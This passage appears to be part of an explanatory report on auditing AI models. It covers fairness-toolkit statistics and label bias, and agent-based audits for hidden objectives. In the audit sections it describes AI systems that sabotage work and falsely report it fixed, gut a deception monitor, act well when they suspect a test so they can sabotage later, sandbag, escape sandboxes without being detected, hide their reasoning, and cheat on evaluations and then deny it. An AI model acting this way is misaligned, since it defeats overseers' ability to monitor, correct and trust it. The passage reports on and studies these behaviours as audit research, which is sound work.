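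Natural language autoencoders raised the success rate of agents that could search all the data, but were almost a distraction for agents with only the pre-training data. They mattered most when there was no data to search. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents then succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the new tool and less than 3 per cent without it, even with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder's training texts also did not include the documents about reward models. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, read the descriptions of its activations and found a reference to known biases in reward models.

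Two features of the test probably helped the new tool. The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not reward models. An auditor who didn't know the answer would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the marking so that a report could win with evidence from the target's activations, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. The change seems reasonable, but it favours the new tool. The auditor and its set-up also differ from those of 2025, so these rates can't be compared directly with the earlier investigator's 13 per cent.

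### Who can use each tool

| Access | Who usually has it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | The developer and its customers | Ordinary questions, invented scenarios and Petri |
| Control over the exact text the model receives | The developer, and anyone who runs a model with public weights | Prefilling, text completion and writing the user's turn |
| Weights and activations | The same people | Steering vectors, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and natural language autoencoders |
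| Training data | Usually only the developer | Search, and autoencoders trained on the target's own data |

AuditBench's three best tools are black-box tools, but not every customer can use them. A company that offers its model only through a chat service adds the turn markers itself, so customers can't leave them out or open the user's turn. Some services allow prefilling. Without such options, an outside auditor can expect roughly the AuditBench baseline of 35.5 per cent, but can still use a helper model to write more varied questions.

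Public weights make the white-box tools possible, but someone still has to build the tools. Training a natural language autoencoder takes a lot of work because it involves two further language models. For popular open models, auditors can often use an existing tool. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has released sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B, and Anthropic has released natural language autoencoders for several open models.

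Such tools may also work on modified versions of a model. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that verbalisers needed no further training to recover words that fine-tuned models had learned to conceal. On three of their four datasets, an auditor with descriptions of only 5 per cent of the tokens was also nearly as likely to find the threat as one with descriptions of them all.

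If the imagined company fine-tuned an open model to score job applications, it could use every white-box tool and search the supplier's data, though probably not the original pre-training data. A rejected applicant couldn't even chat with the model.

Anthropic rebuilt the chocolate-recommending model from Llama 3.3 70B and released the copy with its training data, so outside researchers can practise auditing it with full access. Simple black-box methods failed to uncover the copy's hidden objective. But when the copy exploited errors in reward models, which are used in reinforcement learning, a sparse autoencoder for the original Llama model showed an active feature related to reinforcement learning. Anthropic did not run an auditing game on the copy, so it is unclear whether this feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

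## How cost and coverage grow with scale

An audit can grow in computing, coverage and human work, and these need not grow together. Computing is the processing needed to run the target and the auditing software. Coverage is the range of groups, inputs or behaviours in which the audit could find a fault. Human work is everything people do before the software starts and after it stops. A company could spend a hundred times as much on computing and barely increase coverage, or greatly increase coverage and get more results than its staff can read.

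### Subgroups and sample sizes

A toolkit needs only one pass over the table of decisions to compute a statistic, so doubling the number of rows roughly doubles the time. A laptop can process the COMPAS data, which covers 7,214 people, almost instantly.

The number of subgroups grows much faster. Ten yes-or-no attributes give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subgroups when every attribute is specified. An auditor might also care about subgroups that leave some attributes open, such as women over 40 of any race. Each attribute then has three settings (yes, no or either), which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 subgroups, including the one that contains everybody.

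A computer can check 59,048 subgroups against 7,214 people in seconds or minutes, since this takes about 426 million steps. But 18 attributes would give 387 million subgroups, and 30 would give about 200 trillion.

The data run out much sooner. To estimate a rate p to within a margin m with 95 per cent confidence, an auditor needs a random sample of about this many people:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

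Estimating a rate near 30 per cent to within 5 percentage points requires a sample of n = 323 people. Filling all 1,024 combinations with 323 people each would require about 331,000 people, even if they were spread evenly. The COMPAS data would supply an average of seven people per combination.

Combining fewer attributes at a time helps. If ten independent attributes each split the COMPAS data in half, a subgroup defined by four of them would contain about 451 people, and one defined by five about 225. An auditor could check all 4,520 subgroups that use up to four attributes. Real attributes rarely split people so evenly, so fewer subgroups are usable in practice.

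Even 323 people per group is a small sample for the 80% rule. If the reference group's rate is 30 per cent, any group with a rate below 24 per cent fails the rule, a gap of only 6 points. With 323 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between their rates is about 7 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many people.

Native American defendants are the smallest racial group in the Aequitas example, with 18 people. Only eight of them did not reoffend, whereas three of the six racial groups in the data each have at least 323 people who did not. COMPAS rated three of the eight as high-risk, so the group's false positive rate is 37.5 per cent. That is 1.60 times the rate for white defendants, which fails the fairness test. If COMPAS had rated one of the three differently, the disparity would have been 1.07, which passes. Error rates need especially large groups because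 each is calculated from only part of a group.

Aequitas lets users hide groups from its charts if they make up less than a chosen share of the data. Setting the minimum at 5 per cent hides the Native American and Asian defendants, which avoids a misleading figure but means nobody checks how the model treats them.

Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If a model treats all 59,048 subgroups alike, and each has enough people for a standard test at the 5 per cent level, about 2,950 will still appear to differ by chance. An auditor can demand stronger evidence from each test, but each subgroup then needs even more people.

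### Fairness gerrymandering

An auditor who tests only one attribute at a time can miss an extreme form of discrimination. Imagine a lender that approves everyone from group A in the north and everyone from group B in the south, and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations contain equal numbers of people, the approval rates are:

| | North | South | Both regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
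| Group B | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Comparing the groups and the regions separately gives a disparity of 1 each time, but the decision depends entirely on the combination of the two. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Their example is a classifier that gives the positive outcome only to black men and white women.

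The result can occur without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues found similar but less extreme patterns when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data. For two attributes, the remedy is easy. The user adds a column with a separate value for each combination, and the toolkit treats the combinations as groups. New York's Local Law 144 already requires this grouping for sex and race.

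The remedy cannot extend to every conceivable subgroup. Any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong, and an auditor who may define groups after seeing the results can always choose that set. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a class of subgroups in advance, such as all combinations of protected attributes. They measure how badly the target treats each one as follows:

violation = (subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's rate − overall rate|

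For group A in the north, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The target passes if no subgroup's violation exceeds a limit the auditor sets.

When violations are weighted by group size, the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of full combinations doubles with each one. But very small groups barely affect the measure, so a model could treat them in almost any way without registering a large violation. COMPAS gave a high-risk rating to 46 per cent of all defendants, 59 per cent of Black defendants and 67 per cent of Native American defendants. The gap from the overall rate is larger for Native American defendants, but their weighted violation is more than 100 times smaller than that of Black defendants because there are only 18 of them.

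### Why the worst subgroup is hard to find

Even with enough data, an auditor still has to find the subgroup with the largest violation. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is essentially the same problem as weak agnostic learning, in which an algorithm receives examples with yes-or-no answers. If any rule in a given class predicts the answers better than guessing, the algorithm has to find one that does at least slightly better than guessing. "Agnostic" means that the answers need not come from one of the rules.

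In an audit, the examples are people's protected attributes and the answers are the target's decisions. Suppose the target approves half of all applicants. If it treats some subgroup differently, membership of that subgroup predicts its decisions better than a coin toss. Conversely, if a rule based on protected attributes beats a coin toss, the target approves either the people the rule picks out or everyone else at a rate other than half. For the lender above, the rule "approved if in group A and in the north" is right for three-quarters of people.

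Researchers had already shown that this kind of learning is hard even for simple classes of rules. Kearns and colleagues therefore concluded that auditing is hard too, both for groups defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes and for groups defined by a weighted sum of attributes and a cut-off. Under assumptions about hard problems that were standard at the time, for some datasets no algorithm can complete the audit in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size (polynomial time).

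This worst-case result has little effect on a company with ten attributes, which can check every subgroup. With many more attributes, an auditor has to give up the guarantee and search with ordinary learning methods, which often work well on real data. Kearns and colleagues took this approach with a communities and crime dataset that has 18 protected attributes. They used fast regression methods to search for unfair groups, and trained classifiers that appeared to have roughly equal false positive rates across every group that a weighted sum of the attributes could define, though the search may have missed some unfair groups.

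Such a search can fail without warning. A linear regression of the lender's decisions on group and region would miss the pattern, because neither attribute correlates with the decision on its own. Including the combination of the two would reveal it, but the auditor would have to think of adding it.

Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) note that no efficient algorithm is known for the general problem. But researchers have found efficient learning methods for groups defined by a weighted sum. These methods work when the data follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution or one of a broader family of similar shapes. Yes-or-no attributes such as sex do not follow these distributions, so the methods' guarantees do not cover many attributes in a typical fairness audit.

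### How many random tests are enough

A test generator avoids the shortage of people by inventing them. If a share q of all possible inputs is discriminatory, and the generator picks n inputs uniformly at random, the probability of finding at least one discriminatory input is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a fault affects a fraction q of inputs, each test misses it with probability 1 − q, and all n tests miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a fault that affects 1 per cent of inputs, 300 tests have a 95 per cent chance of finding an example. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 3/q tests, so a fault ten times as rare needs about 3,000. A flip test runs the target at least twice, so 300 flip tests need at least 600 runs.

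The number of tests the formula gives depends on how rare the fault is, not on how many attributes the inputs have. A fault that affects 1 per cent of inputs takes about 300 tests to find with 95 per cent probability, whether the inputs have ten attributes or a thousand. A fault confined to one full combination of ten evenly split yes-or-no attributes affects only 1 input in 1,024, so finding it with the same probability takes about 3,070 tests.

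Udeshi and colleagues use this reasoning to justify the random first stage of their generator, which needs to find only one discriminatory input before the local search can begin. They also use random inputs to estimate q. In their example, they repeatedly drew 1,000 inputs and recorded the discriminatory share, and the average had settled after 400 repetitions, or 400,000 inputs. A single batch of 1,000 is enough for a rough estimate. If the true share is 1 per cent, the estimate will usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of it.

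If 300 random tests produce no hit, the discriminatory share is probably below 1 per cent, but only of the inputs the generator can produce. Free text has no natural equivalent of a uniform sample. A program that assembled applications from random words would almost never write a sentence praising the supplier's products, so q would be close to zero for the imagined hiring model's preference for such praise.

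### Repeating an agent's investigation

The same formula applies to repeated runs of an auditing agent, with q as the chance that one run succeeds. Anthropic's investigator solved the game with the chocolate-recommending model in 13 per cent of single runs. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one success is 43 per cent in four runs (1 − 0.87⁴ = 0.43), 75 per cent in ten and 95 per cent in 22.

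Anthropic reports a 42 per cent success rate for its outer loop, which is very close to the figure for four runs. However, the agent that combined the findings started with ten reports, according to a reading group's notes on Anthropic's study. If the runs were independent, about 75 per cent of such sets would have contained a correct report, so the combined investigation would have failed in at least four out of ten cases where one was available. The loss would be smaller if runs tend to fail together, because fewer sets would then contain a correct report.

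On average, only 1.3 of every ten reports are correct, so counting votes would not identify the right answer if several wrong reports agreed. The confidence stated in the reports is not much help either, since the 781-turn run gave the wrong explanation with 95 per cent confidence. The combining agent has to compare the evidence and possibly run new tests to distinguish between the explanations. A developer who ran AuditBench's agent ten times, with ten guesses per run, would have up to 100 candidate faults to check.

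A better tool can help far more than extra runs, as with the AuditBench target that is sceptical of AI regulation. The table applies the formula to the results of Sheshadri and colleagues for the version of this target with document training and supervised fine-tuning.

| Agent's tools | Successful runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance of success | Tokens the agent writes in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
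| Chat alone | 1 of 16 | 47 | 1.2 million |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 of 16 | 5 | 125,000 |
| Activation oracle | 14 of 16 | 2 | 50,000 |
| Text completion with a helper | 15 of 16 | 2 | 50,000 |

The estimate for chat alone is very rough, because one success in 16 runs is compatible with a true rate from below 1 per cent to about 30 per cent. The last column also leaves out the cost of building the tools and running the helper. Even so, an auditor with the right tool could finish in a small fraction of the runs that chat alone would need.

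The formula does not work with an average success rate, because the rate differs greatly between targets. Across all 56 AuditBench targets, the agent with chat alone succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs, and the formula turns that average into an 83 per cent chance of success within four runs. But if an agent always found the fault in 35.5 per cent of targets and never found it in the rest, its chance of success would stay at 35.5 per cent however many times the audit was repeated.

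Some behaviours seem close to this extreme. In another of Anthropic's tests, the investigator had 50 runs on each of ten planted behaviours. According to the reading group's notes, it failed to identify two of them: writing code that cheats on tests, and deliberately doing poor research. If it never succeeded in 50 runs, its success rate on each of the two is probably below 6 per cent, and a developer would need at least another 50 runs to have a good chance of a single success. A different method would probably be a better use of the money.

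### Tokens, transcripts and hours

Published figures for agents mostly concern the amount of text and time, and they measure different things:

| Test | Scale | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's investigator, 2025 | Ten reports combined in the outer loop | 3 to 8 hours for each run |
| Anthropic's red-teaming agent, 2025 | 255 seed instructions tried twice, and 60 conversations kept | |
| AuditBench, 2026 | 25,000 tokens for each run, and 896 runs for each set of tools | |
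| Anthropic's saboteur test, January 2026 | About 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions | 2 hours for the human auditor |

The investigator's times come from the reading group's notes and depend on which tools the agent used. Ten runs would take 30 to 80 hours one after another, but could finish in a working day if they ran in parallel. People can't divide an investigation this way without hiring more investigators.

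AuditBench compared 13 sets of tools, with 896 runs for each. Its agents generated about 290 million tokens in total. The audits used more computing than this count reflects, because it excludes the text that tools returned and the computing needed to run the target models, each of which has 70 billion weights. A developer auditing one model would need much less. Sixteen runs with one set of tools come to 400,000 tokens of agent output.

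Broad audits get larger as they cover more situations. *Petri*'s first published test, for example, had 1,554 combinations of model and seed instruction.

Even thousands of sessions can miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour appeared in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a sample of 2,300 ordinary conversations (the size of Anthropic's automated audit of each model in April 2026) would have about a 21 per cent chance of including an example. A 95 per cent chance would require about 30,000 conversations. Auditors try to improve these odds by designing situations that make the behaviour more likely, which works only if they have some idea of what might trigger it.

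A toolkit's computing cost is negligible next to any of these figures, but the data it needs is expensive to collect. To compare error rates, the imagined hiring company has to interview applicants whom the model would reject. If each interview takes an hour, its trial of 200 people took 200 hours. Interviewing 323 people in each of 1,024 combinations would take about 331,000 hours, or more than 160 years of full-time work.

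### The work left for people

Language models can now do much of the programming, as Anthropic's evaluation agent does. People still have to decide what a fairness audit should measure, and an older study suggests that many users give little thought to that decision.

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched 11 industry practitioners try out AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn. All had encountered fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit before. Each had used data on about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools to build a model predicting which students needed tutoring. They then explored the toolkits for about half an hour and tried to apply one while thinking aloud.

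Most participants copied code directly from the toolkits' examples. Only one tried to reason about what the choice of metric or protected attribute would imply. Nine assumed sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive attributes. None of the seven considered whether other columns might reveal the same information.

The toolkits also influenced what participants chose to predict. Seven had planned to predict a quantity, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category after seeing that the toolkits supported this better. This can matter a great deal, because a pass-or-fail prediction hides the difference between a student who narrowly fails and one who needs help urgently.

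Time pressure in the study may explain some of the copying, but participants told Deng and colleagues that they would work the same way in their jobs. In an accompanying survey, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem, and only 5 of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for such problems. These samples are small. The researchers also recruited partly through personal contacts and online groups interested in fairness, so ordinary practice may well be worse.

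Participants recognised that they needed help, and several wanted to consult teachers, lawyers or the people who had collected the data. One participant, a data scientist in Sweden, pointed out that datasets there do not usually record race. Without that data, a company has to ask people for their race, infer it with some error, or leave it out of the audit. More computing power does not remove any of this work, which grows with each attribute added to the audit.

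With auditing agents, much of the human work comes after the software has run. Anthropic expects the demand for this work to grow as developers release more models and each audit has to cover more. Its saboteur test shows why reading the results is difficult to automate. The agent's summary and average score for each model clearly identified only one of the three saboteurs, even though the scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. Treutlein and colleagues found that this evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of transcripts, many of which contained milder misbehaviour.

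A few extreme scores can be hard to detect in an average over many transcripts. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the others average 3. The 20 raise the overall average by less than 0.1, which is easy to mistake for noise. Sorting the transcripts by score puts all 20 at the top of the list.

The human auditor found the other two saboteurs largely by reading transcripts with high scores for sabotage or bizarre behaviour. Two hours for 2,100 transcripts allowed about three and a half seconds each, so the auditor had to rely on the scores to decide what to read. A real audit would have taken longer, because the auditor also saw warning signs in the two harmless models and would have followed them up.

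Filtering leaves less to read but can hide faults. The red-teaming agent's 255 seed instructions produced 510 conversations, and the filter kept the 60 that seemed most concerning. A person could read those in a day or two, but would miss any subtle fault that occurred only in the other 450.

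## What each method misses and what a clean result means

When an audit finds nothing, either the target has no fault or it has one that the audit could not detect. A fairness toolkit's blind spots come mostly from the table the user supplies, while an auditing agent's depend on which situations it tries and how the target behaves in them. A developer could also build a model to pass either kind of audit.

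### Groups missing from the table

A toolkit compares only the groups that the user's columns describe. Suppose one in ten applicants to the imagined company has a disability, and the hiring model rejects all of them but invites half of everyone else. If disability is equally common among men and women, the model invites 45 per cent of each sex, a disparity of 1. A column for disability would reveal the problem, but many employers don't have that column.

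A company can try to infer a missing attribute, but wrong guesses make the groups look more alike than they are. The hiring model invites 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women. Suppose the company guesses each applicant's sex from their first name and is right 80 per cent of the time. A fifth of the applicants it labels as men are then women, and a fifth of those it labels as women are men. The apparent rates become 47 and 38 per cent. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's rises from 0.70 to 0.81, so the model passes the 80% rule because of the company's mistakes. This calculation assumes that there are equal numbers of men and women and that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's decisions.

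Some people have no row in the table. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research in which women were less likely than men to see online advertisements for highly paid jobs. An audit of the applicants can't count women who didn't apply because they never saw the advertisement.

### Open-ended text

A toolkit needs a number or a category for each person. If the hiring model also writes a paragraph about each applicant, the user has to choose which feature of the text to measure. The paragraphs about men and women could be equally long and equally positive, yet often describe men as future managers and women as helpful colleagues. Counting words about leadership would expose this difference, but the user would first have to suspect it. An agent that reads the paragraphs might notice the difference without being told to look for it,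 although in a small sample it could mistake chance variation for a pattern.

### Health costs in place of health needs

A biased label is harder to spot than a missing column, because the table looks complete and the toolkit's arithmetic is correct. In a well-documented case of label bias, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for programs that provide extra nursing and primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year.

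The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the program automatically. Those above the 55th were referred to their doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3 per cent. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

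The algorithm did not use race as an input. The bias came from its label, the patient's total medical costs in the following year, which stood in for medical need. Sicker people generally cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an algorithm that predicts costs accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

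An audit against the algorithm's own label, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The ratios, 1.03 and 1.04, are well within the range the 80% rule allows.

Comparing selection rates would have misled the user. Black patients accounted for about 12 per cent of the records but 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic threshold, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. A toolkit would have reported a disparity in favour of Black patients, and equalising the rates would have reduced their share of the program to about 12 per cent.

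The researchers used a simulation to estimate what share of the patients above the threshold should have been Black. They repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

They also trained three new algorithms that differed only in the label. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each one ranked highest:

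| Label | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each algorithm did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but the differences in performance were modest, so a developer who compared only overall accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one label to another. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled depending on the label.

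Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Replacing the label with one that combined predicted health and predicted cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Someone had to know enough about medicine to question the label, but the fix did not require a new fairness algorithm.

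Obermeyer and colleagues mention other labels with the same weakness, such as supervisors' ratings in hiring and recorded crime in policing. Suppose the panel in the imagined company wrongly judged ten suitable women unsuitable. A model that reproduced the panel's decisions perfectly would invite 50 men and 50 women and make no recorded errors, so it would get an ideal value on every measure in the toolkit. But it would reject ten suitable women and no suitable men. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that a model can satisfy measures based on labels while preserving a bias already in the labels.

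### A blind test with three saboteurs

An agent doesn't need a label, but it has to create a situation in which the fault appears. Some AuditBench targets flatter users or promote themselves in ordinary replies, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that chat alone was enough to identify these reliably. In the hardest group, trained on transcripts and with KTO, the agent found the fault in an average of only 22.2 per cent of runs, even though it had ten guesses and the information that there was a fault to find.

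In the January 2026 test by Treutlein and colleagues, a person working with an agent picked out three saboteurs from five models. This came closer to a real audit because the other two models contained nothing for the audit to find. All five came from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. The saboteurs had learned behaviors such as deleting data or breaking code. In one transcript, an employee asks a saboteur to repair a crashing program that checks AI outputs for signs of deception. The saboteur empties the program's lists of warning signs, so it can no longer detect anything, and reports that the program is fixed.

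The human auditor put the chance of sabotage above 97 per cent for the three saboteurs and below 50 per cent for the two harmless models. Coin tosses would get all five right only once in 32 attempts, so the result probably wasn't luck. But three saboteurs are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. A method that catches only 37 per cent of saboteurs would still catch all three 5 per cent of the time.

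Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, and they also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. But the test was harder than usual in one respect, because the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. One gave a false and misleading report when it was supposed to be monitoring another AI. The auditor treated this as a warning sign but could not find a second clear example. Average scores alone would have distinguished all three saboteurs from the released Sonnet 4.5, without anyone reading transcripts.

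On most tasks unrelated to Anthropic, the saboteurs behaved much like the harmless models, so an audit made up of general conversations could easily have cleared all three. Even in this game, the auditor missed a simple clue. When the researchers gave one saboteur the opening words "The next time I'm deployed," it continued with a plan to sabotage Anthropic.

### Targets that recognise a test

Another transcript from the same test shows how a target could pass by behaving well. A supposed employee demands that a saboteur deploy an AI model outside the company without authorisation. In its written reasoning, the saboteur mentions its hidden goal and considers whether the request is a test. It reasons that if it is, refusing might earn trust and more freedom to sabotage later. It then refuses, correctly. An auditor who saw only its actions would have counted this conversation in its favour.

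Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. It also considers that a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in an OpenAI safety test and in similar real use. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it meets during a task. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent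 of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases, so they sometimes mistook real work for a test.

The models' success depended on which test they thought they were taking. When they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded in only 22.8 per cent, presumably because they took the genuine warnings for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong objective moved the results strongly in opposite directions. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

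*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that found an effect in the more worrying direction. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when an added line identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task. The result is compatible with OpenAI's, because the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures.

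Auditing agents are especially prone to this problem because they invent much of what the target sees. According to Infobae, OpenAI reports that each generation of its models is better at detecting inconsistent tool results, synthetic data and contrived obstacles. A scenario that passes as real with one model may therefore fail with its successor. Even a simulation that starts from real conversations can be recognizable as a test if the invented tool results do not fit the conversation.

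The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case. Two of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, could tell test scenarios from real deployment when asked to. That doesn't mean they behaved differently during the tests, but the clean result is weaker evidence that those two wouldn't sabotage research in real use than it would be for a model that couldn't tell the difference.

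### Models that are harder to monitor

Written reasoning exposed the saboteur model that refused, but AISI's latest findings suggest that auditors will be less and less able to rely on such evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. Developers typically use one AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Much of an auditing agent's work is the same kind of review.

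Without writing anything down, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

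In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. When Claude Mythos 5.2 tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without raising an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so the released model may behave differently. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

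In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 also considered whether it was being evaluated. An auditor can measure this only while the model writes such reasoning down or an interpretability tool can detect it. A later model that mentioned tests less often might have stopped noticing them or merely stopped writing about them.

### Planted and natural faults

All the agent success rates in this comparison come from tests on faults that researchers planted. Anthropic warns that such behaviours may not represent those in real models. There are reasons to think the rates could be either too high or too low for real models.

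Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones because the training that creates them is narrow. Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, found that simple interpretability methods can reveal what some models learned from synthetic documents. Ordinary training mixes far more material, so a natural fault may not leave such a clear trace. Researchers also check that a planted behaviour appears reliably in suitable scenarios, whereas a natural one might depend on a combination of circumstances that nobody has thought to try.

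Planted faults may also be harder to find, since researchers often train the target not to confess. But models sometimes fail to disclose natural faults too. AISI gave five leading models 475 runs each on cybersecurity tests, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers or getting round network restrictions. When asked, they identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone, so the cheating differs from a hidden objective, but an auditor who relied on the models' own accounts would miss much of either.

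Auditing agents do find natural faults. OpenAI's agents caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked them, and fabricating records without telling the user. These findings don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults the agents missed. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds for the same reason.

Two separate audits of the same model can give a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. If the first finds ten faults and the second finds eight, including four of the first one's ten, the second has found 40 per cent of the first one's faults. If it also found 40 per cent of all the faults, there are about 20 in total. The two audits together found 14, so they missed about six. This estimate requires the audits to miss faults independently. If both tend to overlook the same ones, the true total is higher.

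### No failures in n cases

When an auditor tests n random cases and sees no failures, the result puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for random tests gives the highest rate, p, that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
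|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 2,300 | 0.13% | 1,300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The limit applies only to cases drawn the same way as the test cases. If the imagined company tests 300 random applications from this year and finds no failures, it has learned something about this year's applicants, but much less about next year's if it starts to recruit abroad. The cases also have to be independent, and the auditor has to recognise every failure. If the auditor notices only half, the limit doubles to about 6/n.

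An auditing agent's scenarios are not a random sample of ordinary use, because a person or a model designed them to provoke bad behaviour. Finding no failures in 2,300 staged conversations therefore does not show that the failure rate in ordinary use is below 0.13 per cent. The real rate may be far lower if the scenarios are much more likely to provoke failures than ordinary use is, but it could be higher if they omit the one situation that triggers the fault.

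A toolkit's pass needs a different calculation because the toolkit compares two rates instead of looking for a single failure. Suppose a model invites 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.90, which passes the 80% rule. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.67 to 1.21, so the true ratio could well be below 0.80. Even with unlimited data, the pass would apply only to the chosen groups, statistic and label. A model can pass one fairness test and fail another on the same data, as COMPAS does.

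### The value of a clean agent audit

For a hidden objective, the relevant question is how likely the model is to have one after an agent has looked and found nothing. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Let r be the probability of a hidden objective before the audit, and d the chance that the audit detects one that exists. If the audit never raises a false alarm:

probability after a clean audit = r(1 − d) / [r(1 − d) + (1 − r)]

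If 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, r is 10 per cent. Anthropic's investigators solved their game 42 per cent of the time when they combined their findings. At that rate, an audit would catch 42 of the 100 models and miss 58. The other 900 would also get a clean result. Of the 958 clean models, 58 would have a hidden objective, so a clean result lowers the probability of one from 10 per cent to 6.1 per cent.

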